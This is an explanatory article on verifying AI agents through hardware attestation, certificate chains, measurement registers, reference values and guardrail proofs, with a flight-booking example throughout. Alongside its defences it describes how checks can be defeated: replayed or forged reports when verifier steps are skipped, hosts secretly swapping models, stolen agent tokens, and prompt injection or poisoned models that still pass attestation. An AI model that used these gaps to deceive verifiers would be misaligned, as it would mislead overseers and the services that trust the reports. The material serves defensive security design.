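# Runtime Attestation and Privacy-Preserving Identity Checks for AI Agents

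## Deciding what to check about an AI agent

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools and online services, usually for a person or an organisation. Runtime attestation lets a remote service check what software an agent is running. Hardware in the agent's computer records what software is present and signs the record, and does so again while the software runs. Privacy-preserving identity checks let a service establish a fact about an agent, such as that a person has allowed it to spend $400, without learning who that person is. The two belong together because the evidence a service needs to accept an unfamiliar agent can also expose the agent's user.

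*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an agent to find a flight that suits their medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets them to a job interview that their current employer should not hear about. Suppose an AI company hosts the agent on its own servers. The airline's website then receives a request from an unfamiliar program, and the airline has to decide whether to show it fares, open the traveller's stored profile or take a payment.

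Airlines could have several reasons to ask who is using their services. Flanagan mentions settling liability when a booking goes wrong, offering agents a more efficient interface, keeping out malicious traffic, and protecting businesses that depend on advertisements and upgrade offers, which agents never look at. Travellers have little reason to help protect the advertising. Each reason requires different information, and for some the airline may not need to identify the agent at all.

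### Four meanings of "the agent's identity"

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate four things that people tend to run together:

- **The model** is the trained artifact: its weights (the numbers that fix how it turns input into output), its architecture and its training history.
- **The configured agent** is a particular set-up of a model, with the instructions a developer wrote for it and the tools it may call.
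- **The running instance**, which Otsuka and colleagues call the workload, is one execution on one machine under one cloud account.
- **Delegated authority** is what a person or organisation has permitted the agent to do on their behalf. Any model, configured agent or instance can carry it.

In the flight example, each of these can change while the others stay the same. The AI company may move its service to a newer model during the traveller's search, leaving the instructions, the running process and the traveller's permission as they were. It may instead rewrite the instructions so that the agent favours a partner airline, or add a tool that reads the traveller's calendar, without changing the weights. If a server fails halfway through the booking, the company restarts the agent on another machine, and the airline then deals with a new instance of the same configured agent. The traveller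 can also raise the limit from $400 to $600, or cancel the trip, without any change to the software.

Most current systems do not make these distinctions clearly. Agents commonly reach other services through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to act on their account with another service without giving it the password. OAuth identifies the program by a client ID. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposal to the internet standards body IETF, points out that an agent platform registers one client ID and runs all its agents under it. An airline that blocks a misbehaving agent by client ID therefore blocks every customer of that platform. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls the client ID "uninformative" for the same reason. Agents are often even harder to tell apart inside companies. In an industry survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite,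 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, which are secret strings that work for any program that sends them, and only 21.9% gave agents their own identity.

McGuinness's remedy is to give the instance, platform, model and runtime environment separate fields, so that one can change without affecting the others. The proposal also forbids deriving an instance's identifier from its cryptographic key, because operators routinely replace keys, and each replacement would make the agent look new and cut it off from its history. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) extends the point to network addresses and devices, which an agent may change while remaining the same agent for its user's purposes.

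### Four kinds of check

NIST, the US standards institute, defines an identifier in its digital identity *Glossary* as a data object that belongs to one entity, and no other, within a given context. **Identification** means finding out which entity that is. **Authentication** is the process by which a claimant proves possession and control of something tied to an account, which for software is usually a secret key. **Authorisation** is a decision to grant access. NIST wrote these definitions with people in mind, but *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) applies identification, authentication and authorisation to agents and poses separate questions about each. The planned project excludes, for now, external agents from untrusted sources, which are the kind the airline faces.

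**Attestation** adds evidence about the software itself. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the IETF's architecture for remote attestation. An attester (here the AI company's machine) produces evidence about its own state, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party (the airline) acts on the result. The document distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the machine, from trust, a choice the relying party makes, so an airline may learn exactly which program is calling and still refuse to deal with it.

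For the flight, the airline learns from identification that it is dealing with session 9f2c of the AI company's travel agent. Authentication shows that whoever sent the request holds the key registered for that session. Attestation gives evidence that the machine is running version 12 of the agent's software. Authorisation happens twice. The traveller permits the agent to book, and the airline then decides whether that permission is enough to open the profile or issue a ticket. None of these checks can replace another, because even flawless software may be acting for a traveller who never asked for a flight, and a program with a traveller's genuine permission may copy every medical note it sees.

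Some documents use "attestation" more loosely. McGuinness also applies the term to a platform's signed statement about its own agents, but does not let services treat the model name in that statement as independently verified. The proposal gives more weight to evidence rooted in hardware or a statement from someone other than the platform.

### The cryptography behind the checks

A **hash** function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common SHA-256 function. The same input always gives the same hash. Changing one word of an agent's instructions produces a hash that looks unrelated to the old one, and finding two different inputs with the same hash should be infeasible. So anyone who has the hash of an approved program can compare it with the hash of the program actually present, without storing or seeing the program.

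A **key pair** consists of a private key *sk*, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may know. The owner of the private key makes a **digital signature** on a message *m* by computing

σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*),

and anyone else can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which succeeds only if somebody with the private key signed exactly that message. A signature hides nothing, and as NIST's definition notes it gives no protection against replay: an eavesdropper can record a signed message and send it again tomorrow. Protocols deal with this by having the signer include a nonce, a random number that the other side has just chosen and will use once.

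The airline still has to know whose public key it is looking at. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given name. The airline must then check the authority's own key, which another authority may have certified in turn. This **certificate chain** ends at a trust anchor, a public key the airline already holds because it came with the software or arrived securely by another route. To check a request from the travel agent, the airline uses the anchor's key to verify the authority's certificate, the authority's key to verify the AI company's certificate, and the company's key to verify the message. If any signature is invalid, the whole check fails.

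### Why a valid credential is no evidence about the software

Signature verification takes a public key, a message and a signature. It does not check which program computed the signature, so a person, a different model or a thief can each produce a valid one with the private key. Access tokens and API keys are weaker still, because the sender usually only has to send the secret.

Thieves have exploited this on a large scale. In August 2025 attackers stole OAuth tokens connected with Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, and used them over about ten days to take data from companies' Salesforce systems. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. The tokens were real, so they gave the attackers the same access as Drift. At Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the keys were visible to anyone who viewed its web pages'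 source code. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that a researcher at the security company Wiz found the keys would have let a technically competent outsider pose as any agent on the site. The researcher also found that nobody could tell whether a post came from an agent or from a person pretending to be one.

Engineers can partly protect against token theft by binding each token to a private key and requiring a fresh signature with every request, so that a stolen token is useless on its own. They can also lock the private key in hardware that will not release it. These measures do not stop the AI company in the flight example from misusing the key, because it holds the key legitimately and chooses which program uses it. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent's host, here the AI company, as the main adversary.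 A host can substitute another model, alter the agent's output or impersonate the agent, and most agent identity schemes assume that it will do none of these things.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how often hosts swap models. It audited unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, whose customers included academic researchers. The audit used a fingerprint test, which sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints, each sold under the name of a particular model, 11 failed the test and another three gave answers well away from the official model's. On MedQA, a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. These results show that a seller can advertise one model and apparently deliver another.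 However, Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a conclusion about the model without proving it. The 24 endpoints also belonged to only three resellers, and the figures give no rate for established AI companies.

Detection is harder when a provider diverts only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a statistical test for this and explains that the task is difficult because honest providers also change hidden settings and default instructions, which shifts the answers too. The airline is in a worse position than any of these auditors because it sees searches and completed forms, not a model's replies to test questions. A declaration from the AI company would not settle the matter either. McGuinness's proposal requires the platform to issue a new statement after changing the model, but the server that relies on the statement cannot tell whether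 the platform has done so.

Ordinary secure web connections have the same gap. Authentication establishes who is at the other end but gives "no assurance regarding the integrity" of the software running there, according to *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026). Attestation closes only part of the gap. Otsuka and colleagues observe that when an agent follows instructions planted in a web page (an attack known as prompt injection), its credentials remain valid and the approved code is still running.

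### Choosing the least information for the purpose

Lists of what an agent should disclose tend to be long. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for disclosure of the instance, the operator, the person or process that authorised it, the tools, the scope, the period of validity and enough evidence to reconstruct later actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates the agent's own short-lived identity from a delegation token, but the token still carries the person's name, the task, the permitted tools, the budget and an expiry date. A company may well want all of this information about its own agents, but an airline needs far less to sell a seat.

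| What the airline wants to do | Least information that serves | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Show public fares | None | Any identity |
| Limit traffic | Proof that the client is within a quota, tied to something costly to obtain in bulk | The names of the agent, its user and its model |
| Allow a payment | Proof that the payer has approved this amount to this airline and has not withdrawn the approval | The purpose of the trip, the payer's full budget, the model |
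| Release sensitive data, such as a stored passenger profile | Proof of authority over that one record, and attestation of the software that will receive it | The machine's serial number, the rest of the traveller's instructions |
| Assign liability later | A reference for this booking, signed by an organisation that can trace it to the instance, the person and the permission | The person's identity at the time of the request |

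Counting agents is nearly useless for limiting traffic because agents are so easy to create. Moltbook had more than 1.6 million registered agents when Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind them, and the Wiz researcher claimed to have had a single agent register a million accounts. A quota has to be tied to something scarcer, such as a paid subscription, and the airline does not need to know whose subscription it is.

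The payment row relies on Flanagan's point that a service can establish that an agent has authority to do something without knowing who gave it that authority. For example, an airline needs a passenger's name to issue a ticket, but it can ask for the name at booking, after the agent has compared flights without giving one.

Liability looks like the strongest case for full identification, but much of the identifying can wait until after the transaction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for people to be able to establish which agent did what, for whom and with what authorisation. If the agent spends $700 against a limit of $600, the airline has to show that it received an approval covering $700. The traveller and the AI company can sort out whether a new model or a badly written instruction caused the error. A reference that the company can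 trace during a dispute is enough for that, provided the company keeps its records and is still around to answer.

Asking for more than the purpose requires also shuts people out. Otsuka and colleagues warn that strict credential rules sort agents by how much their owners can spend on identity systems, so a hobbyist's harmless agent fails where a large company's passes. They also warn that rejected agents tend to move to channels nobody monitors. This is a good reason to keep the heavier checks for requests that need them, such as a request for the traveller's stored profile. *RFC 9334* lists the release of confidential data, including health data, as a standard use of attestation. The traveller's permission is not enough here, because it does not show whether the program about to receive the medical notes is the one the traveller agreed to use.

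## Verifying a signed report of the software on a remote machine

Before an airline sends a traveller's medical notes to a program on an AI company's server, it needs evidence about the program that the company could not have made up. A signed statement from the company doesn't provide this, because the company's own software would write and sign it. Remote attestation puts the signing key inside the processor instead. The company can request signed reports about its software, but it cannot read the key or change what the processor writes in the reports.

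### How a TEE isolates software and signs for it

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read and change the memory of every virtual machine, so whoever controls it can copy the medical notes or replace the agent's code while the agent runs. A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) is a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its operator, and that can sign reports about its contents. A **confidential virtual machine** is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, so an agent can run in one with little or no change to its code.

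*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how this works on AMD's server chips. A small separate processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. The controller encrypts data as it is written to memory and decrypts it as it is read back, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. But the hypervisor still decides where each page of memory is physically stored, so it could swap two pages or restore an old copy of one without decrypting anything. The chip therefore keeps a table of which page belongs where and checks it on memory accesses. A mismatch raises an error inside the virtual machine.

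The Secure Processor also holds the key that signs reports. It derives this key from secrets that AMD fuses into each chip during manufacture and from the version numbers of the chip's firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). No software is supposed to be able to read the fused secrets. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a real AMD chip.

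The operator can still switch the virtual machine off or refuse to pass on its reports, and some information may leak through timing. The design also relies on whoever houses the machine not to attach equipment to its memory or tamper with the chip. This is a problem in the flight example, where the airline wants to check the AI company and that company houses its own servers. Attackers with physical access have extracted signing keys and forged reports.

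### From nonce to verdict

A single check runs as follows:

1. The verifier chooses a nonce and sends it to the AI company's machine.
2. The hardware measures the software, which means hashing it piece by piece. It does most or all of this while the software loads, so the measurement is usually ready before the nonce arrives.
3. The software in the TEE asks the chip for a report and passes on the nonce. The chip puts the nonce, the measurement, its firmware versions and the machine's security settings into one document and signs it. An AMD report is about 1 KB long and leaves 64 bytes for the nonce or other data that the software supplies.
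4. The verifier checks the report and issues a verdict, and the airline decides what to do about it.

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) adds two roles to those of attester, verifier and relying party. An endorser, typically the chip maker, vouches for the signing hardware. A reference value provider, typically the software's maker, supplies the measurements that approved software should produce. One organisation may hold several of these roles, so the airline should check who holds each. If the AI company both supplies the reference values and runs the verifier, the airline is again relying on the company's word.

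The report can reach the verifier in two ways. In the **background-check model**, the agent's machine gives its report to the airline, which forwards it unread to a verifier it has chosen and gets a verdict back. In the **passport model**, the machine sends the report to a verifier first, receives a signed verdict, and sends that to the airline. It can show the same verdict to a hotel or a car-hire firm. Google Cloud issues such verdicts as signed tokens, which a recipient can check offline with a downloaded root certificate.

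With the passport, the airline does not have to call the verifier during the booking, and it only has to understand the format of verdicts. However, a verdict can be out of date, because the AI company could change the software after collecting it. For the medical notes, the airline should instead have its own verifier send a nonce at the time of the request, or accept only verdicts that are at most a few minutes old. Either way, it must trust the verifier. RFC 9334 allows a relying party to seek evidence about the verifier too, and Microsoft runs its hosted verifier, Azure Attestation, inside a TEE.

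Each platform has its own report format, which makes the four steps harder to implement. The open-source verifier Trustee, for example, treats Intel and AMD machines as two platforms and the same chips on Microsoft's cloud as two more. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out that each format needs its own code to parse data that an attacker may have written, and a bug in the code for one format can compromise the verifier's results for every platform. In their design, the attester points to the checking code for its platform, and the verifier runs that code in a sandbox and records its hash in the verdict. With faster cryptography on the verifier's side, this added less than 3 milliseconds for AMD reports. The airline must also approve this hash, because a dishonest attester could supply code that accepts any report.

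*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), published by the IETF as RFC 9711, a proposed standard, defines a common format for the report's contents. A token is a signed list of named claims, in either JSON text or a compact binary form, and it can carry the original evidence or the verifier's verdict. The simplest example has five claims: a nonce, a permanent serial number for the device, a number for its manufacturer, and the software's name and version. No claim is compulsory, and recipients ignore claims they do not recognise, so two valid tokens may have almost nothing in common. An industry that wants to rely on tokens therefore has to agree on a profile, which fixes the claims and algorithms for a particular use. The standard vocabulary for verdicts, with grades such as "affirming" and "contraindicated", was still a draft in July 2026.

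### How measurements accumulate

The hardware condenses everything it measures into one or a few registers. It updates a register by the rule

new = H(old ‖ H(component)),

where H is a hash function, ‖ joins two strings end to end, *old* is the register's current value and *new* is the value that replaces it. The register starts at zero. Software can add to it but cannot set it to a chosen value.

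Suppose a machine loads its firmware, then the operating system's kernel, then the agent program. AMD and Intel use SHA-384 here, which produces hashes 96 hexadecimal digits long, so this example uses two-digit numbers instead. Joining 31 and 58 gives 3158, and H of a joined number is its remainder after division by 97. Suppose the three components hash to 31, 58 and 07. Someone then alters the kernel, and its hash becomes 14.

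| Component loaded | Intact | Kernel altered |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 0031 → 31 | 0031 → 31 |
| Kernel | 3158 → 54 | 3114 → 10 |
| Agent program | 5407 → **72** | 1007 → **37** |

The verifier expects 72 and receives 37, although the agent program has not changed. The loading order matters too, since loading the program before the kernel gives 67. In this toy example, an attacker with the altered kernel could cheat by loading a program that hashes to 42, because 1042 leaves a remainder of 72. With SHA-384, nobody can feasibly find such a program.

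The rule works only if something trustworthy measures each component before it runs. The firmware hashes the kernel before starting it, so an altered kernel runs too late to remove its own entry. AMD's Secure Processor applies a version of the rule to each page of initial memory and includes the page's address, type and access permissions, so the same code at a different address gives a different result. The final number does not show which component changed. Systems that must identify it keep a log of every step, which the verifier replays to check whether it produces the signed value.

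On a typical AMD machine that loads its kernel directly, the measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the small initial file system, the kernel's start-up options and the processor's initial state. It leaves out disks that the system mounts later, code that it downloads and everything that happens in memory afterwards, so it doesn't change when an attacker exploits a bug in the running agent. Requesting a second AMD report doesn't help, because the new report has a new nonce and current firmware versions but the same launch measurement, which stays fixed for as long as the virtual machine runs. Runtime attestation therefore needs registers that software can extend as it loads more code, and the AI company has to arrange for the model and the agent's instructions to be recorded in them.

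### The verifier's checks, and the cost of skipping one

Asad and colleagues describe these checks for AMD chips. Other platforms have their own versions of most of them.

1. **Certificate chain.** The verifier follows the signatures from AMD's root key to an intermediate key, from there to the individual chip's key, and from that to the report. If it skips this, anyone with a laptop can generate a key pair and sign a report that contains the approved measurement. The verifier also has to keep its own copy of AMD's root key, since an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a false one.

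2. **Revocation.** The verifier looks for the certificates on AMD's list of withdrawn ones. Without this step, an attacker who has extracted a chip's key can go on signing false reports after AMD has disowned it. The step is easy to leave out. In Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a walkthrough for Intel machines, it is a separate option on the command line.

3. **Firmware version.** The verifier sets a minimum version. An operator could otherwise install old firmware with a known hole, break into the TEE through it, and still obtain valid reports. Because the signing key depends on the firmware version, old firmware should be unable to sign as new. Asad and colleagues note an exception: researchers extracted the underlying secret from an early generation of these chips by software alone, which let them forge reports for any version. AMD has patched the initial way in.

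4. **Debug setting.** Debug mode lets the host look inside the virtual machine. A verifier that ignores the setting may approve exactly the right software, with exactly the right measurement, while the operator reads the medical notes out of its memory. On AMD chips the setting is one bit in the report's policy field, which also holds other launch settings. AWS has a safer default for its Nitro Enclaves, where debug mode turns the measurements into zeroes and so makes the comparison with the reference value fail.

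5. **Nonce.** The verifier confirms that the report contains the number it has just sent. If it does not, the AI company can run the approved software once, save the report, switch to other software and send the old report for ever.

6. **Measurement against reference value.** Every check so far can succeed for any program at all, because an attacker can rent a genuine TEE and run spyware in it. The comparison with a reference value is the only one of the six that concerns which software is running.

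In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tested the last two checks on an emulated TPM, a security chip that keeps measurement registers. A report with a fresh nonce and the expected values passed. When Sokolov changed the value that stood for the AI model, the signature was still valid but the comparison failed. Replaying the first report in answer to a new nonce also failed, as did attaching a valid report to a false record of the agent's actions. Sokolov used no real hardware or certificate chain, so the experiment shows that the checks catch different kinds of cheating but does not measure how hard the hardware is to break.

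A builder following Google's walkthrough could easily stop too soon. The first tool checks Intel's certificates, the signature and the nonce, and then reports that verification succeeded. At that point the user knows only that some software is running on a genuine Intel chip. A second tool compares the firmware with Google's reference values, but neither tool checks the user's own application.

### Where reference values come from

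Suppose the airline's verifier receives a measurement and the AI company confirms that it belongs to version 12 of the travel agent. The airline now knows that the program is the one the company calls version 12, and it can tell if the program later changes, but it doesn't know whether version 12 sends a copy of the medical notes to an advertiser. According to a talk at FOSDEM (2024), an open-source software conference, any supplier whose code goes into the machine can likewise ship a malicious program and provide the correct reference value for it.

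Publishing the source code helps only if outsiders can connect it to the hash. Compilers often insert timestamps or use the newest version of a library, so two people who build the same source can get different files and different hashes. A **reproducible build** removes these variations, so that anyone who compiles the source gets the same file, byte for byte. The airline does not have to rebuild the software itself. In *Transparency has value*, deeglaze suggests that somebody who trusts their own build environment can rebuild it once and sign a statement that the measurement matches the source. The airline's verifier then only has to check that signature.

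The inputs used to calculate the expected launch measurement must also match those of the remote machine. For AMD, these include the number of virtual processors as well as the firmware and kernel, because each processor's initial state goes into the hash. The signed reference values described in Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* therefore list one AMD measurement for each processor count. They list Intel measurements by the amount of memory.

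Practical CoCo's *Reproducibility* ranks the weaker evidence available when nobody can reproduce the build. With published source alone, an outsider can read the code but cannot show that the machine runs it. If a maintainer also signs the finished program, the outsider has the maintainer's promise that it matches the source. A signed record from an automated build system is stronger evidence that names the exact source and dependencies, though anyone who breaks into the build system can falsify it.

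Public logs address the separate risk that a supplier gives one customer a special version of the software. Microsoft runs a service that records software signatures in a public, append-only ledger. If the airline accepts only measurements that appear in such a log, the AI company cannot secretly run a doctored agent for one traveller, because the doctored version would need its own public entry. The log does not stop anyone from publishing bad software, so somebody still has to check the entries.

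Audits suit companies that will not publish their code. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed Google's Confidential Space, a service that runs customers' programs in TEEs. The firm read the launcher's source code, tested the exchange with two hosted verifiers and examined the system's settings. An audit applies to the version the auditors saw, so it is most useful to a remote verifier when the auditors also sign that version's measurement. Agent software changes often, and each release would need a new signature.

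*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that open firmware, documentation and audits cost money and bring unclear returns, which may deter organisations. An AI company has another reason to hold back, because its agent's code is a trade secret. The most realistic arrangement for the airline is probably to use an auditor that both sides accept, with a public log to show that the AI company runs only what the auditor approved.

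### What each platform measures and who signs

Reports from different platforms cover different amounts of software, and only some of them carry a chip maker's signature.

| Platform | What it measures | Who stands behind the signing key | What the measurement omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Virtual firmware in one register; firmware settings, boot loader and kernel in three more; a fifth is free for applications | Intel | Applications, unless software adds them |
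| AMD SEV-SNP | Initial memory and processor state, in a single register | AMD | Everything loaded after launch |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The whole program image, plus separate values for the kernel and the application | AWS | The AWS hardware and hypervisor underneath |
| NVIDIA GPUs | The GPU's own firmware | NVIDIA | The model and the program using the GPU |

Intel's design suits agents best, because the AI company can use the free register to record software it loads after start-up. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains that the hardware signs this register along with the others. On AMD machines, later measurements usually go into a **virtual TPM**, a software imitation of the security chip, so the verifier has to trust whoever runs that software.

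AWS's Nitro Enclaves are isolated compartments attached to an ordinary Amazon virtual machine. Their measurements are convenient because AWS provides separate values for the image file, the kernel and the application, and the build tool prints all three in advance. But the signed document's certificate chain ends at AWS's own root certificate, so Amazon vouches for its own machines. The anonymous KRAB Framework's *Platform Baselines* concludes that a compromised AWS could forge these documents without any hardware revealing it. Enclaves also lack the memory encryption of the Intel and AMD designs. They do protect against an AI company that rents from Amazon and wants to misrepresent its software, which may be all the airline needs.

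A large model runs mostly on GPUs, which a report on the CPU alone does not cover. NVIDIA's confidential-computing GPUs sign reports with a key that NVIDIA certifies. On Google's cloud, the user relies on Secure Boot, a start-up setting that admits only signed software, to ensure that the driver is official, and uses a separate tool to check the GPU's firmware. According to Google's documentation, the firmware check may fail with a mismatch in one record, and only a full stop and restart of the virtual machine clears it. A verifier that rejects every mismatch will therefore sometimes reject a machine that nobody has tampered with.

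### What the clouds leave outsiders unable to audit

Cloud companies put their own firmware, and sometimes more, between the chip and the customer's software. What a verifier can conclude from a signed report therefore depends on the cloud, even when the AMD or Intel chip is the same.

| Cloud service | What the signed report covers directly | What an outsider cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Intel TDX | Google's firmware, then the boot loader and kernel | What the firmware does |
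| Google, AMD SEV-SNP | Google's firmware and the initial processor state | What the firmware does; the virtual TPM that measures the rest |
| Azure, Intel TDX | Microsoft's paravisor | That the running paravisor matches its published source |
| Azure, AMD SEV-SNP | Microsoft's paravisor | What the paravisor does |
| AWS, AMD SEV-SNP | Amazon's firmware, with hashes of the kernel inside it | How Amazon inserts the hashes |
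| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The customer's whole image | Everything beneath the image |

**Google** publishes its firmware as a compiled binary with signed reference values, so an outsider can download it and confirm that its hash matches the report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that Google has not released the source and that outsiders cannot reproduce the build. The essay also identifies a weakness in the tables that the host gives each virtual machine at start-up to describe its hardware. These tables can contain code that the kernel executes with access to protected memory. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, one of Intel's registers covers the tables, so changing them would alter the report. But Google's signed reference values cover only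 the firmware's register, so the verifier has no official value to check the tables against.

On AMD machines, Google's hardware report covers only the firmware and processor state, and a virtual TPM that Google manages measures the boot loader and kernel. Google now keeps a public registry of its Intel hosts, so the essay's claim that nothing ties an Intel report to Google's own data centres is out of date. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, has built the registry lookup into its own verifier. Google's documentation is inconsistent about which technologies its hosted verifier supports. One page lists only an older AMD technology for confidential virtual machines, while another also lists Intel TDX, so a builder should test the service before designing around it.

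**Microsoft** normally places a paravisor in the confidential virtual machine, a layer of its own software that has more privilege than the customer's operating system and can therefore access that system's memory. The chip measures the paravisor, and a virtual TPM inside the paravisor measures the customer's system. Microsoft links the two measurements by including the virtual TPM's public key in the hardware report, and Azure also issues a certificate for that key. An outsider verifying the agent therefore relies on Microsoft's code to measure it accurately.

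Part of that code is now open. In February 2026 Microsoft made new Intel TDX machines generally available. An employee posting as simranparkhe (2026) wrote in *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs* that they were Azure's first confidential computing product to run on OpenHCL, Microsoft's open-source paravisor. According to Practical CoCo, outsiders still cannot reproduce the production builds, so they can read the source but cannot prove that the machines run it. KRAB Framework describes the paravisor on Azure's AMD machines as still closed.

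**Amazon** has the most open firmware of the three. AWS publishes the source of the firmware for its AMD SEV-SNP machines, and customers can rebuild it to get an identical file. The virtual machine also requests its report directly from the AMD chip, without a paravisor. However, KRAB Framework reports that Amazon's hypervisor inserts the hashes of the kernel into the firmware before launch, and outsiders cannot check that step. Amazon also offers a virtual TPM for ordinary machines, which reveals much less. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* states that the two registers for Amazon's early boot code hold constant values so that Amazon can update the code without disrupting customers' checks. A verifier therefore cannot tell one version of that code from another.

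KRAB Framework concludes that no public cloud in 2026 offers an unbroken chain of measurements from the chip to the application without some trust in the cloud company, and that only a physical server under the user's full control does. This is the wrong advice for the airline, because an AI company with its own servers can in theory offer the most complete report, but it also has the physical access that the chip makers' guarantees do not cover. If the company rents from a cloud instead, the airline has to trust some firmware it cannot inspect, but the AI company has no physical access to the machine.

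## Extending the report to the agent's model, instructions and tools

Suppose the AI company rents a confidential virtual machine from a cloud provider and the airline's verifier accepts the machine's report. The airline still knows little about the agent, whose behaviour depends on the model's weights, the developer's instructions, the available tools and what the agent remembers from earlier conversations. The machine usually loads these after the hardware has taken its launch measurement. If the agent uses a model on another company's servers, the weights never reach the machine.

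### What an ordinary report leaves out

A model's weights can exceed 100 GB, and hashing a file that large at every start would delay the agent. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, recommend authenticated encryption instead. Their framework is a draft for public comment from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and two security companies. The operator stores the weights in encrypted form, and decryption fails if anyone has altered them, so the machine checks the file while loading it. This stops outsiders from tampering with the weights, but an AI company that holds the key can encrypt a different model. The airline therefore also needs the file's hash, which the framework tells operators to record, and a reference value to compare it with. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents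 Handle Secrets*, a survey of TEEs for agents, note that a model poisoned during training still passes attestation, so even a matching hash does not show that the model is sound.

The developer's instructions are short and easy to hash. Spina and colleagues advise keeping them in separate files. If they are in the program's source code, only the hash of the whole program covers them, and a verifier cannot tell an altered instruction from an updated library. The traveller's request differs every time, so nobody can publish a reference value for it, but a report can still include its hash to show which request the agent received.

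A list of tools and permitted web addresses is just as easy to hash, but the hash does not cover what the tools do. An outside flight-search service can change its code or return false prices without changing the agent's report. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and services. Forough and colleagues describe an analysis that found an MCP tool server can claim any permissions, because the protocol has no way to attest them.

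An agent's memory changes with every conversation, so it has no fixed reference value either. A builder can protect it from the machine's operator by encrypting each entry and numbering it from a counter that only goes up. Without the counter, the operator could restore a copy from before the traveller cancelled the trip, and the agent would pass every check and still book the flight. Neither measure ensures that what the agent stored was true. According to Forough and colleagues, no deployed framework yet protects vector stores, the searchable databases in which many agents keep their long-term memories.

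When the agent sends its prompts to another company's model, the measured program can fix the address it contacts and check the server's certificate. The airline can then establish that the agent reached the named provider, but it must trust the provider about which model answered, unless the provider runs the model in its own TEE or proves the computation cryptographically. The audit of resellers by Zhang and colleagues gives good reason not to rely on a seller's claims alone.

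*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes a common format for such facts, built on the IETF's attestation tokens. The claims include a hash of the model, a hash of the policy on what inputs the agent may receive, the addresses it may call and an identifier for its owner. For a model behind an API, the token carries a model identifier, which the verifier matches against a signed statement from the provider. An agent with several models has a nested token for each, and different organisations can sign them.

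The proposal is an individual draft from an engineer at Huawei and is set to expire on 20 August 2026. It mentions prompts and tools only as possible additions, and it recommends tying the claims to hardware only "where available". A token containing a model hash may therefore be backed only by the operator's signature, so the airline has to check which key signed it.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

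A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers and blocks those that break its rules. Users normally have only the developer's word that an agent has one. Developers could settle the matter by publishing the whole agent, but most regard its instructions as a trade secret. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, get round this by measuring the guardrail and leaving the agent private:

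1. The developer puts the guardrail in an open-source wrapper program and starts the wrapper in a TEE. The hardware measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent, which the hardware does not measure. The agent can reach its model only through the wrapper.
3. A user sends an instruction *x* and the agent produces a response *r*. The wrapper requests a report that contains its own measurement *m* and the value *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
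4. The user verifies the signature, compares *m* with the measurement of the published wrapper, and hashes *x* and *r* to confirm that the result is *d*.

Anyone can read the wrapper's code and see that it passes responses through the guardrail before requesting a report. A valid report therefore shows that the response passed through the guardrail. The developer can rewrite the agent's instructions without changing *m*.

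Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on chat services. They ran it in an AWS Nitro Enclave with GPT-5.1 as its model. The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a program that looks up an answer's factual claims on the web.

They then simulated cheating, and verification caught all 10 attempts to run the guardrail with an altered line of code, all 100 reports with a changed byte, and all 100 responses that differed from the one in the report. Hashes and signatures should catch every such change, so these results confirm that the software works as designed but do not measure how hard it is to break into the enclave.

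| Step | Ordinary server | In the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
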